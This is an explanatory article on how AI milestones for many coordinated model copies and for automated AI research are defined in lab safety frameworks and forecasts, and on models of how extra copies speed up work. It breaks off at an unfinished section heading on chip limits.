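# AI milestones defined by what many coordinated copies can do together

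## What it means to set a milestone for many AI copies

An AI milestone is a level of ability, set in advance, that people use to judge progress in artificial intelligence. Most milestones concern one system doing one task, such as beating the world champion at Go or passing a bar exam. Some of the most ambitious concern very many copies of a model working together. The best known is the "country of geniuses in a datacenter", a phrase from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Another is automating all the research in an AI lab. These milestones are harder to check than an exam result because testing one copy doesn't show what a million copies would achieve together.

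### Instances, agents and collectives

A model is a large file of numbers. Its developer trains it through a long computation that adjusts the numbers until the model predicts text and carries out tasks well. To run the model, an operator loads the file onto chips and starts a process that reads and writes text in units called tokens, each about three quarters of an English word. An *instance*, or copy, is one such running process, with its own task and its own context (the text it works from). An *agent* is an instance with tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and a goal to pursue over many steps. An agent's *single-instance ability* is what it can do alone with stated tools, time and budget. A *collective* is many agents running at the same time toward a shared goal, with some way to divide the work or share results.

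Agents load the hardware unevenly. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Benchmark for LLM Inference* describes a typical session in which the context grows with every turn, the agent pauses while its tools run, and it may start subagents that work in parallel. Often the next request cannot begin until an earlier one has finished.

Copying matters because a developer that has just finished training a model already has enough chips to run an enormous number of copies. According to *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* (2024), training a model takes several orders of magnitude more computation than running one instance. *Before smart AI there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs* argued that the more an AI costs to train, the more copies of it the training budget could run.

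People can't be copied, so a university that trains one outstanding chemist has only one. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, an interview from early 2026, Patel said that AI copies can share what they know, and that a firm that has vetted one can hire as many more as it likes without the usual risk of a bad recruit. He argued that if AI "workers" are so much easier to take on than humans, slow adoption by firms doesn't explain well why their economic effect has been modest so far, and that they more likely still can't do the work. Amodei replied that even very good software takes time to adopt, because of hurdles such as legal review and security permissions.

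### Amodei's definition, clause by clause

Amodei defined "powerful AI" in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) and repeated the definition in full in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). Most of its six clauses are about a single copy.

The first clause requires the model to be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to prove unsolved theorems, write very good novels and build difficult software from scratch. The second gives it every interface that a person working remotely has, including text, video, mouse, keyboard and internet, and requires it to use them more skillfully than the most capable humans. The third requires autonomy, meaning that the model can take on a task of hours, days or weeks and complete it as a good employee would, asking questions where necessary. The fourth is that the model has no body but can operate robots and laboratory equipment through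 a computer. A tester could in principle check all four with a single instance, given enough time, although Amodei allows that the "model" might itself consist of several interacting models.

The fifth clause combines the number of copies with the speed of each copy. The resources used to train the model can run millions of instances of it, which Amodei matched to the cluster sizes he expected by about 2027, and the model takes in information and acts at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. The number of copies depends on the hardware and on how much of it each copy needs.

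Only the last clause is about how the copies work with one another. Each can work independently on unrelated tasks, or all can work together as human colleagues would, perhaps with some groups of copies trained for particular jobs. Joint work needs a great deal of coordination, while unrelated tasks need none. Human collaboration is a loose standard for joint work because human groups vary so much. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* cites a 2010 experiment in which groups solved visual puzzles, negotiated over resources and played checkers. Their results depended more on how well the members coordinated than on the average or highest intelligence in the group. A model could therefore meet the first five clauses even if its copies worked together poorly.

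The definition also gives the size of the country only as "millions". In the 2026 essay, Amodei asks the reader to imagine 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel laureate, and to consider the situation as a national security adviser would. He says that AI runs "hundreds of times faster than humans", and then assumes a tenfold speed advantage. He does not explain how he arrived at 50 million. Five million copies at ten times human speed would do about as much work as 50 million people, but in the thought experiment the 50 million also have the speed advantage. *'Country of geniuses in a data center'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported the essay under a headline that credited every AI cluster with the brainpower of 50 million Nobel winners, which presents Amodei's illustration as a forecast.

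The definition also does not specify what the country of geniuses would accomplish. Amodei treats that as a separate question, and his answer is more restrained than the image suggests. He guesses that biology would speed up tenfold, making 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10. He argues that many major discoveries do not depend on one another, so different groups could pursue them in parallel. But some must wait for others, and experiments on cells and animals cannot be hurried. He is very skeptical that any number of geniuses could fit a century of biology into one year.

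### How many copies a cluster can run

The "millions" in the fifth clause can be worked out. If a cluster has G chips, each chip produces r tokens per second in total for all the copies it serves, and one copy needs s tokens per second, then the number of copies that can run at once is

N = (G × r) / s

*We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* illustrates the method with now-dated figures from April 2024. Meta trained its Llama 3 70B model on a cluster of about 24,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each of which could produce about 2,000 tokens per second. The whole cluster could therefore produce 48 million tokens per second, enough to run 1.2 million copies at 40 tokens per second each.

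The calculation assumes that every chip switches from training to running copies and stays busy. It also assumes that every copy writes without a break. Agents do pause, which leaves room for a chip to run more copies. Long contexts reduce the number it can run, because they take up memory and slow the chip down.

The most important assumption, that r and s are independent, is false. A chip is most productive when it processes many copies in one batch, but then each copy waits longer for its next token. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* compare this to the choice between a bus and a race car. In one configuration from August 2026, raising the speed of each user's output from about 25 to 260 tokens per second cut the total output of each chip from about 5,900 to 200 tokens per second. Dividing total output by speed gives about 236 slow copies per chip, or 0.77 fast ones. Running copies about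 ten times faster therefore reduces their number by a factor of about 300. 100,000 such chips could run 23.6 million slow copies or 77,000 fast ones. Both counts are upper limits, since the totals appear to include the tokens that the model reads as well as those it writes, but the ratio between them holds. Artificial Analysis, which tests hardware with recorded sessions of real coding agents, also reports that running more agents at once increases total output but slows each agent.

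So the two halves of Amodei's fifth clause compete for the same chips, and how severely depends on what "human speed" means. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, from October 2025, took the speed of human thought to be about 380 words a minute, or some 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, which is a little over 8 tokens per second. By this measure the slow copies run at three times human speed, short of Amodei's minimum of ten, and the fast ones at about thirty. Amodei had a less demanding measure in mind. He noted in 2024 that AI systems could write a page in perhaps 20 seconds, and counted this as already 10 to 100 times faster than a person. For a page of 500 words that is about 33 tokens per second, not far above the slow setting. His measure suits a model that writes its answer straight out, but it overstates the speed of one that reasons at length first, because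 most of that model's tokens go into the reasoning.

Epoch AI avoided the problem by counting work instead of processes. It estimated that OpenAI's hardware could produce about 19 trillion tokens a day with GPT-5, then the company's leading model, and compared that output with the number of tokens that match one person's working day. If a token from the model is worth a token of human thought, the daily output equals the work of about 80 million "digital workers". A second method used software tasks that the evaluation group METR had timed with human programmers. GPT-5 used between 100,000 and a million tokens on work that takes a person an hour, which gives 2.4 to 24 million workers. The combined estimate was 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. It covers only tasks that GPT-5 could do, and Epoch AI warned against reading the figure as 7 million jobs.

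Such counts go out of date quickly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimated that the leading data center of mid-2024 had the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips and projected that the largest of 2026 would have 1.4 million. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. By November 2026 the largest site by power was New Carlisle, which Amazon runs for Anthropic, at about 1,037 megawatts in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. A site's capacity need not all go to one training run, so these figures show how much computing a developer could bring together, not how much any developer has used for a single model. The cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has also fallen by about 13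 times a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*.

With 1.4 million chips and the 2024 values for the other inputs, the formula gives 70 million copies of Llama 3 70B. Those copies would not be a country of geniuses. The number of copies is probably the easiest part of Amodei's definition to meet. It is harder to make each copy good enough and to get the copies to work together.

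### An organization as the milestone

OpenAI's version doesn't specify the number of copies. In July 2024 Bloomberg's Metz and Ghaffary (2024) reported that the company's leaders had drawn up five levels on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI) and regarded the scale as a work in progress. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) lists the levels: chatbots, which converse; reasoners, which solve problems as well as people do; agents, which take actions; innovators, which help with invention; and organizations, which can do the work of an organization. The scale does not quite fit OpenAI's own definition of AGI, which Goldman (2024) quotes in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress* as an autonomous system that "outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", and she asked in her headline where AGI was on the scale.

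OpenAI's top level is defined by a result, whereas Amodei lists the properties of the system. A single extraordinary instance could reach OpenAI's level, and so could ten thousand middling ones that divide the work well. Some researchers take the second route seriously. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), a paper from Google, argues that AGI could emerge from groups of agents that each fall short of it, much as a corporation does things that no employee could do alone. Richard Ngo's *AGIs as collectives* (2020) had already noted that developers may have to trade smarter individual AIs against more copies. OpenAI's level doesn't specify which organization it means, how large, or at what cost. The milestones for automated AI research are meant to be more exact on these points.

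### Throughput and reach

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes three forms of superintelligence, which are summarized in *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading group's guide to the relevant chapter. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects and improves when it gains members or organizes them better. A quality superintelligence does intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do, just as humans do work that other animals cannot. Corporations come closest to the collective form, but AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* notes that Bostrom reserved the term for something far more powerful than any human group so far.

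Amodei's country combines all three because it is a collective of millions of copies, each of which has both quality and speed. When judging a milestone, it helps to separate two things a larger collective might gain. *Throughput* is how many tasks of a given difficulty it finishes per unit of time. *Reach* is the difficulty of the hardest tasks it can solve.

If a thousand clerks each process twenty tax forms a day, they process 20,000 together, and a second thousand clerks would double that. But if the office has to prove a hard theorem and no clerk knows enough mathematics to do it, the thousand will not prove it this year, and a second thousand will probably not help. The extra clerks double the office's throughput without extending its reach, meaning the range of problems it can solve. More clerks can extend reach, though usually with diminishing returns, if the theorem splits into cases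 that a clerk can manage, or if each clerk has a small chance of finding the proof and someone in the office can recognize it.

Greater speed can shorten some jobs that extra copies cannot. If a job has ten one-hour steps, and each step needs the result of the one before, a thousand clerks take ten hours, the same as one clerk. A clerk who works ten times faster takes one hour. *Superintelligence 5* makes the same comparison with searching for a fact online: a person working at ten times the speed finds it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching side by side find it only a little sooner than one. The guide concludes that a fast mind can generally do whatever a comparable collective can, without the overhead of communication. It allows one counterexample, that the members of a group may bring different knowledge and approaches. Copies of a single model start with less of that variety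 than a group of people, which is perhaps why Amodei suggests training some of them for particular tasks.

Bostrom uses "reach" more broadly. The three forms differ in direct reach, meaning the tasks each is good at as it stands, but they share the same indirect reach, because any of them could eventually build the others. For example, a large enough collective of ordinary minds might design a better mind. Direct reach is what counts for a milestone with a date, because building another form could take a long time.

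The distinction affects how hard it is to reach OpenAI's top level. A call center is an organization, and most of its work is throughput. If one agent can handle a customer's complaint, ten thousand agents can handle ten thousand complaints. A pharmaceutical company has routine work too, but it also has to find drugs that nobody yet knows how to make. A collective's success at answering complaints, however many, isn't evidence that it could find those drugs.

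## How the milestones for automated AI research are defined

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have a practical reason to define automated AI research precisely. Each publishes a safety framework that lists levels of ability at which its models would call for stronger precautions, and the ability to do AI research is on all three lists. They include it because, if AI takes over the work of improving AI, models that can help with weapons or cyberattacks could arrive faster than the companies can test and secure them. If a model reached the higher of OpenAI's two thresholds for AI research, the framework would require the company to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

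The definitions in these frameworks and from outside researchers mostly rely on three kinds of test. A lab passes a *substitution test* if AI could replace a stated group of its staff at a stated cost. It passes an *acceleration test* if AI's own contribution speeds up AI progress by a stated factor. It passes a *removal test* if removing the people would slow progress by less than a stated amount. A lab can easily pass one of these tests and fail another, even though they sound like descriptions of the same event.

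### Replacing the staff

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a threshold that AI can cross by passing either a substitution test or an acceleration test. Version 3.4, in effect since July 8, 2026, covers AI that can automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields that affect international security, such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI itself. For now, Anthropic evaluates only AI research, where it expects its models to be strong and easier to assess. Its models would pass the substitution test if they could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at competitive costs, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of 5.

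A lab that spends $1 billion a year on researchers would reach the milestone with AI that did their work for $5 billion. Anthropic doesn't explain the factor of five, but a limit looser than equal cost makes sense for a warning, because AI gets cheaper. If running costs fall 13-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimated, AI that costs five times as much as the staff today would cost the same within eight months.

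Anthropic's earlier threshold was much lower. According to Anthropic's online change log (2026), the company split its threshold for AI research into two levels in March 2025. A model reached the lower level if it could fully automate the work of one junior researcher working remotely. The higher level required dramatic acceleration. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower level, but added that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and took more subjective judgment than it would like. Two weeks later, Anthropic rewrote the whole policy, and the current version has no entry-level threshold.

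Moving the threshold from replacing one junior researcher to replacing a whole research staff changes it from a test of what a single agent can do to a test of what many agents can do together. A junior researcher works on questions that someone else has chosen, and someone else checks the results. Ten thousand agents that could each do this job would let a lab do more work, but people would still have to choose the questions. A whole research staff includes those who choose the questions, divide up the work and notice when a project has gone wrong. AI that replaces all of them has to do these things too, with some agents directing others.

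The new threshold also fits its purpose better. Anthropic wants it to capture the onset of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI improves AI at a growing pace, and automated junior work might contribute to that without starting it. The new threshold is harder to check, though. A tester can give an agent a junior researcher's tasks and grade the results, but giving a collective the whole job of a research staff would come close to putting it in charge of the lab.

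Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026) defines its milestone by the work of a team. A model reaches "ML R&D automation level 1" (for machine-learning research and development) if it can take over all the work of "any team of researchers at Google" whose job is to make AI more capable, at a roughly comparable all-inclusive cost. This cost limit is stricter than Anthropic's. The word "any" is ambiguous. It could mean each team considered separately, in which case the agents that replace one team can still get advice and corrections from the human teams around them. It could also mean all the teams at once, which would remove that help and require Google to have enough chips to run every replacement at the same time. Anthropic's phrase "entire set" rules out the first reading, which is easier to meet.

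Neither company specifies how productive the replaced staff are. Researchers at AI companies already work with agents, so a replacement might have to match either what the researchers would achieve unaided or what they achieve with agents, which could be far more. Both tests also leave some people in place. Anthropic's covers research scientists and engineers, but presumably not the people who buy chips, run data centers or manage the company.

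### Speeding up progress

Anthropic would consider its acceleration threshold crossed if it saw, or expected, AI capabilities as a whole improving at twice the normal rate. Progress has to be double both the rate the company would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without significant help from AI. It must also be plausible that automated research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, rather than more staff, more chips or a general rise in productivity, so that progress would probably accelerate further if the trend continued. The test doesn't depend on whether people or AI do most of the work.

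Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of progress in one. Anthropic illustrates this with *effective scaling*, which multiplies the growth in computing power, or compute, by the gain in algorithmic efficiency (how much less compute a better method needs for the same result). If compute and efficiency each grow threefold in a normal year, the effective scale-up is 3 × 3 = 9. At double the rate, a lab achieves 9 × 9 = 81 in a single year, because the gains from successive years multiply.

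Anthropic warns that doubling researchers' productivity need not double the rate of progress. In its example, the lab's chips arrive no faster than before, so compute still grows threefold, and researchers can affect only algorithmic efficiency. To reach the threshold of 81, efficiency must then grow 81 / 3 = 27-fold in a year. Since 27 is 3 × 3 × 3, the researchers would have to fit three normal years of algorithmic progress into one. If they managed two, the total would be only 3 × 9 = 27. Doubling their productivity might not get them even that far, because they would still have to wait for experiments to run on the same chips.

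Anthropic has had to clarify its acceleration threshold. Version 3.0, from February 2026, referred to compressing two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. Readers noted that this could mean either the progress of AI capabilities or the productivity of researchers, and in April version 3.1 specified capabilities. Version 3.4 addressed the case where AI progress is steady or even slowing, but still dramatically faster than it would be without AI tools. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, because there may be no reason to expect runaway progress if other factors keep slowing progress as much as AI speeds it up. That is reasonable for a warning about runaway progress, but it means that a lab could owe most of its progress to AI without crossing the threshold.

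OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds for what it calls AI self-improvement. A model reaches the lower one, "High", if its impact equals that of giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how they worked in 2024. This threshold measures the help that goes into research, which Anthropic chose not to count. In November 2026, OpenAI judged that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached this level (safety report, quoted in Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, 2026).

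OpenAI's higher threshold, "Critical", is fully automated AI research, indicated by either of two signs. The leading indicator is "a superhuman research-scientist agent". The lagging indicator is that the model produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and can sustain this pace for several months. OpenAI's example is the step from its o1 model to o3, sped up to four weeks, which implies a normal time of about 20 weeks.

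A fivefold speed-up is a far higher bar than a doubling. In terms of Anthropic's example, a full year at five times the normal rate would multiply effective scale by 9^5, or about 59,000. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a critique of the framework, notes this difference between the two companies. It objects that OpenAI doesn't define "generational improvement" or "several months", and asks how a superhuman research scientist would differ from AI that is already superhuman at narrow tasks. These objections matter because OpenAI itself decides when the threshold has been crossed. According to the critique, the safety report for GPT-5.5 listed outside evaluators for biological and cyber risks but none for self-improvement.

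The lagging indicator is also slow. If each generation takes four weeks, a lab that waited three months to be sure would have produced about three new generations by then.

Google's "acceleration level 1" has no numerical threshold. A model reaches it if Google has used the model to accelerate AI development and progress is "substantially accelerating from historical rates" as a result. In addition to testing the model, Google may consider how much AI has sped up its own research. Google expects the acceleration to come from systems of models integrated with workflows, not from the model alone. Someone who stole the model would not get the rest of the system, so Google recommends a lower level of security here than for its automation threshold.

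### Taking the people away

In a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, AI forecasting researcher Ajeya Cotra defines AI research as fully automated if the leading AI company's progress on relevant benchmarks would slow by less than 25% if it fired all its technical staff. She calls the 25% threshold arbitrary, and notes that for someone who expects powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast.

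The 25% test is one point on a longer scale. Let V be the speed of progress with people and AI together, V_H the speed with people alone, and V_A the speed with AI alone. Cotra's milestones are then:

- *Adequacy*: V_A > 0. AI can make some progress without people, however slowly.
- *Parity*: V_A > V_H. Losing the AI would slow progress more than losing the people.
- *Full automation*, by the 25% test: V_A > 0.75 × V.
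- *Supremacy*: V_A > V. Progress would speed up if the people left.

Farm machinery has not even reached adequacy. Cotra writes that yields would probably fall by well over 90% without it, but would fall by 100% without people, because tractors don't plow fields by themselves. Chess is at the other end of the scale, since a human partner adds nothing to a strong chess computer and at best defers to it on every move.

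The farming example shows why an acceleration test can't replace a removal test. An acceleration test compares V with the past speed of progress, without using V_A. Tractors made farms far more productive without making farmers unnecessary, and research agents could likewise make a lab far more productive while it still needs human researchers.

Removal tests also have problems. If chip supply is the main limit on a lab's speed, the lab might slow by 20% without its people and only 10% without its AI. It would pass the 25% test even though its AI contributed less than its people, and only the parity test would reveal this. Cotra also doesn't specify how long after the researchers are fired to measure the slowdown. Agents might continue for weeks with projects that people had planned, then get stuck. No lab would actually fire its researchers to run the test, and Cotra expects adequacy to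 be especially hard to notice because nobody would hand research over to AI that could barely manage it.

### Milestones for coding and research taste

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, at first included the number of agents in its milestones. For *AI 2027*, a scenario it published in April 2025, it defined a "superhuman coder" as an AI system that a company could use to run 30 times as many agents as it has research engineers, on 5% of its compute. Each agent would complete coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. A company with 600 engineers would need to run 18,000 agents to meet this definition. If they lost nothing to coordination, they would do at least 900 times as much coding as the engineers. A "superhuman AI researcher" likewise had to match what the best researchers could do if they were 30 times as fast and there were 30 times as many of them.

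The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) introduced a less demanding milestone, the *Automated Coder*, which could replace all the coders on a project to build AGI. If someone brought the system back to the present day, a project with the AI and no human coders would have to go as fast as one with human coders and no AI. The first project could spend 5% of its compute on running the AI. This is a parity test restricted to coding, and it specifies that the human coders have no AI help, which Anthropic and Google leave open. The definition no longer fixes the number or speed of the copies, since only their joint output matters.

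A lab with only an Automated Coder would still need people to decide what to try. The group uses the term *research taste* for the skill of setting directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. Its current version of the superhuman AI researcher must meet the coding milestone and also, using 1% of the compute, show as much research taste as the project's human researchers would if they were all as skilled as the best of them. This compute share is smaller than the coding milestone's because people now spend less labor on choosing experiments than on coding them.

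### OpenAI's intern and researcher

Apart from the thresholds in its framework, OpenAI has research goals named after jobs: an "automated research intern" and an automated AI researcher. An intern is a single junior worker, so the first goal resembles the entry-level threshold that Anthropic dropped. If a shortage of interns isn't what limits the lab, AI could do an intern's tasks well and hardly affect the lab's overall speed.

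OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, from September 2026, lists both building the automated researcher and finding ways for people to stay part of the self-improvement loop. OpenAI could therefore build the automated researcher and still keep people in the research process, whether or not they were needed.

Milestones defined by job titles are also open to dispute. After OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached the intern goal, the forecasting site FutureSearch (2026) estimated a 43% chance that the announcement met the milestone's strict requirements. One difficulty was whether the system counted as "autonomous".

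### One lab, judged by every test

A hypothetical lab shows how much the tests' results can differ. It employs 1,000 researchers, 600 of them engineers, for a total of $1 billion a year. They work with 40,000 agents, which cost $2 billion a year to run, a tenth of the lab's $20 billion compute budget. The agents can do any of the engineers' coding tasks five times as fast as the best engineer, but they choose experiments only about as well as the lab's median scientist.

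The lab's fastest sustained progress before it had agents was a 9-fold effective scale-up per year. We define this speed as 1.0 and assume that the staff would still reach it today without AI. With their agents, the staff reach 1.7. Without the staff, the 40,000 agents would reach 0.9. If the lab rented more chips and ran 80,000 agents, for $4 billion a year, the agents alone would reach 1.2.

| Test | Verdict on the lab | What the definition leaves open |
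|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, substitution | Passes against unaided staff, fails against staff with agents | Number of agents; whether the staff have AI help |
| Google, automation | Fails | Number of agents; whether the staff have AI help; whether AI replaces every team at once |
| Anthropic, acceleration | Fails: the speed-up is 1.7, not 2 | Number of agents; their compute; how much people help |
| OpenAI, High | Almost certainly passes | Number of agents; their compute |
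| OpenAI, Critical | Fails: the speed-up is 1.7, not 5, and no agent is a superhuman scientist | Number of agents; their compute; how much people help, if the lagging indicator is used |
| Google, acceleration | Probably passes | Number of agents; their compute; how much people help; the size of the speed-up |
| Planned Obsolescence, parity | Passes with 80,000 agents, fails with 40,000 | Number of agents; their compute |
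| Planned Obsolescence, 25% slowdown | Fails: 29% with 80,000 agents, 47% with 40,000 | Number of agents; their compute; the period |
| AI Futures Project, Automated Coder | Passes | Number and speed of agents |
| AI Futures Project, superhuman coder of 2025 | Fails: the agents are 5 times as fast, not 30 | None of copies, speed and compute |
| OpenAI's research intern | Probably passes | Number of agents; effect on the lab's progress |

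Whether the lab passes Anthropic's substitution test depends on whether the agents are compared with the staff working unaided or with the staff using agents. The 80,000 agents outpace the unaided staff, at 1.2 against 1.0, and cost four times as much, which is within the factor of 5. But they fall well short of the 1.7 that the staff reach with agents. If the staff are treated as one team, the lab fails Google's test under both comparisons. The agents are productive enough to match the unaided staff but cost too much. Their $4 billion cost is arguably comparable to the $3 billion for the staff and their agents together, but their output is too low.

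The result of the parity test depends on compute, because Cotra doesn't specify whether the lab may rent more chips once its staff are gone. Compute also separates the two coding milestones. On 5% of its compute, the lab can run 20,000 agents, or 33 for each of its 600 engineers. That is enough agents to meet the older definition, which they fail only because they are too slow. Together they easily produce more code than the 600 engineers, which is all the Automated Coder milestone requires.

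Now suppose that growth in the lab's supply of chips slows. The staff alone would reach only 0.5, the staff and their agents 1.0, and 80,000 agents alone 0.9. The lab moves no faster than it did before it had agents, so it fails the acceleration tests of Anthropic and Google and the lagging indicator in OpenAI's Critical threshold. Yet firing every researcher would slow it by only 10%, so it easily passes Cotra's 25% test. Anthropic excluded this kind of case from its acceleration test in July 2026. The lab could still cross Anthropic's threshold by substitution, because the agents would do far more than unaided staff at four times the cost.

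The opposite can also happen if chips are plentiful and the agents become superb assistants but can't choose experiments well on their own. The lab reaches 2.5 with its staff but would stall within weeks without them. It passes Anthropic's acceleration test and fails every removal test, including adequacy. Doubling the number of agents wouldn't help if none of them could decide what to try next.

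## What theory predicts when copies are added

How much a lab gains from running more agents depends on what is slowing its work. Four simple models from computer engineering, probability theory and economics each cover one obstacle: steps that have to happen in order, attempts that usually fail, overlapping effort, and a shortage of chips for experiments. To compare the models, this section applies each one to a lab that goes from one agent to 1,000 equally able ones.

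### Steps that have to happen in order

Amdahl's law, which the computer engineer Gene Amdahl proposed in 1967, gives the gain from adding processors to a computation. Suppose a share s of a job has to happen in sequence and the rest divides perfectly among N agents. The job then takes s + (1 − s)/N of the time one agent would need, so the speed-up is

S = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

If 5% of the job is sequential, 10 agents finish it 6.9 times as fast as one, 100 agents 16.8 times and 1,000 agents 19.6 times. The speedup can never exceed 20 times, because adding agents doesn't shorten the sequential 5%.

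Research has many such steps. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), the economist Phil Trammell gives the example of engineers trying to double a robot factory's productivity. However many engineers there are, they won't do it in ten minutes, because they have to find, build and test improvements, probably over several rounds. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once, so s depends on the tools as well as the job. AI experiments have the same problem. More chips let a lab run more experiments at once, but Trammell argues that shortening each one takes better technology, such as faster chips.

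The law also applies to work that AI can't do at all. If AI can do a share f of research tasks almost instantly and people still do the rest, the speed-up is 1/(1 − f). METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* puts f at 25–50% in January 2026, an educated guess that implies a speed-up of 1.33 to 2. At 50%, the speed-up can't exceed 2 even with a billion agents, whereas agents able to do 99% of the tasks would allow a speed-up of 100. METR chose this version as a conservative one, which assumes that a lab can't make up for a slow human task by doing more of the automated ones.

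In another respect, Amdahl's law overestimates the speed-up, because it leaves out the time spent on coordination. The programmer Maxim Khailo, in *Why Adding More AI Agents Makes Your Team Slower* (2026), reports that he shipped about 14,000 lines of code a month by hand and over 70,000 with four agents. By his figures, eight agents would produce about 67,000. Lines of code are a crude measure, and the limit may be one man's attention, but adding even a little coordination time to Amdahl's formula produces the same rise and fall. If each agent adds 0.01% of the original job's time in messages and merging work, the job takes s + (1 − s)/N + 0.0001 × N of its original time. With s still at 5%, the speed-up peaks at about 14 with 97 agents. With 1,000 agents it is 6.6, slightly worse than with 10.

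### Many attempts at one problem

Agents can also work on the same problem separately, in the hope that one of them solves it. If each has a chance p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each copy has an independent 0.1% chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one of 1,000 copies solves it is about 63%. Adding copies can therefore let a group do more work and also probably solve some problems that a single agent would almost certainly fail.

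Adding copies only slowly increases the length of the problems they can solve. Suppose a problem is a chain of steps and an agent gets each step right 90% of the time. One agent has an even chance of finishing a chain of about 7 steps. With a thousand agents, there is an even chance that at least one finishes a chain of 69 steps, and with a million, 135 steps. Each further thousandfold increase in agents adds about 66 steps, because the chance of finishing a chain without error shrinks exponentially with its length.

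The result is very different if the group can check each step. All 1,000 agents try the first step, the group keeps a correct attempt, and everyone continues from there. If the agents' errors are independent, the chance that all 1,000 fail at the same step is negligible, so the length of the chain hardly matters. This is one reason to expect more from large groups of agents in formal mathematics, where a computer can check every line, than in work where errors show only at the end.

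Without a reliable check, extra attempts may help little. If the checker for the earlier problem with p = 0.001 accepts every right answer but also 1% of wrong ones, a thousand attempts yield on average one right answer and about ten wrong ones that pass the check. A lab that picks one of these at random is correct about 9% of the time, even though there is a 63% chance that at least one attempt is right. Ten thousand attempts wouldn't improve the lab's odds, since they would yield about ten right answers and a hundred wrong ones that pass.

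If p is zero, no number of attempts helps, and a tiny p can be just as bad. Trammell considers trying to find a better AI model by testing every possible one. Even if each parameter (one of the numbers that make up a model) were a single bit, a model with 10 trillion parameters would have 2^(10 trillion) possible versions. Storing them all would take a structure too large for light to cross in the age of the universe. For more attempts to help, agents have to be good enough at guessing where to look.

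### Overlapping research

Economists who study growth have a standard way to allow for researchers who get in each other's way. In one common form, the rate of progress is

dA/dt = L^λ × A^(1 − β)

Here A is the state of technology, such as the efficiency of AI algorithms, and L is the number of researchers. The parallelisation exponent, λ (lambda), measures how well their efforts add up. At λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. At λ = 0.5, 1,000 researchers count as about 32, the square root of 1,000. A lower λ can reflect duplication, which is especially wasteful in research. A second robot is as useful as the first, but Trammell notes that a second copy of a paper describing the same algorithm adds nothing.

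The philosopher Toby Ord estimated λ for AI agents in a post quoted in *Import AI 475* (Clark, 2026). He found that four agents needed about twice as many tokens in total as one agent to perform equally well. Each of the four therefore needed about half as many tokens as the single agent, so running in parallel they could in theory finish in half the time. This fits λ = 0.5, at which four agents count as two. More generally, Ord estimated that ten times as many agents have three to five times the effect, which implies a λ of about 0.5 to 0.7. If this held up to 1,000 agents, they would count as 27 to 125 and use 8 to 37 times as many tokens as one agent for the same result.

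The other exponent, β (beta), measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find as technology advances. Once AI does all the research, more efficient algorithms let the same chips run more agents. If the number of agents rises in proportion to A, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ − β), so progress keeps accelerating if λ is larger than β and slows down if it is smaller. METR's range for β is 0.3 to 1, so a λ of 0.5 could be larger or smaller than β.

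Forecasters can avoid this problem by looking at history. In the model, if algorithms have improved faster than research effort has grown, then λ exceeds β. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* concludes that they probably have, and that AI able to fully automate its own development might therefore produce dramatically better AI within months, even with a fixed supply of chips.

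Trammell objects that this extends a constant λ far beyond the numbers of researchers for which we have historical evidence. Under the formula, a lab with enough researchers could advance at any speed. He adds a ceiling that depends on what he calls parallelisation technology, meaning whatever helps researchers divide, coordinate and recombine their work. He gives Anthropic's tools for running teams of agents as an example. If a lab's tools could coordinate only 100 researchers, 1,000 agents would count as 100 before the exponent was applied, giving 10 instead of 32 at λ = 0.5.

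The effect of full automation then depends on how fast the ceiling rises. If it keeps up with the number of agents, Forethought's conclusion stands. If it rises more slowly than the number of agents but faster than the technology, progress still explodes, but later and less sharply. If it rises even more slowly, automation might raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely. Trammell thinks a lack of researchers usually mattered more than the ceiling in the past, which would explain why historical data contain so little evidence about the ceiling.

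### Too few chips for the experiments

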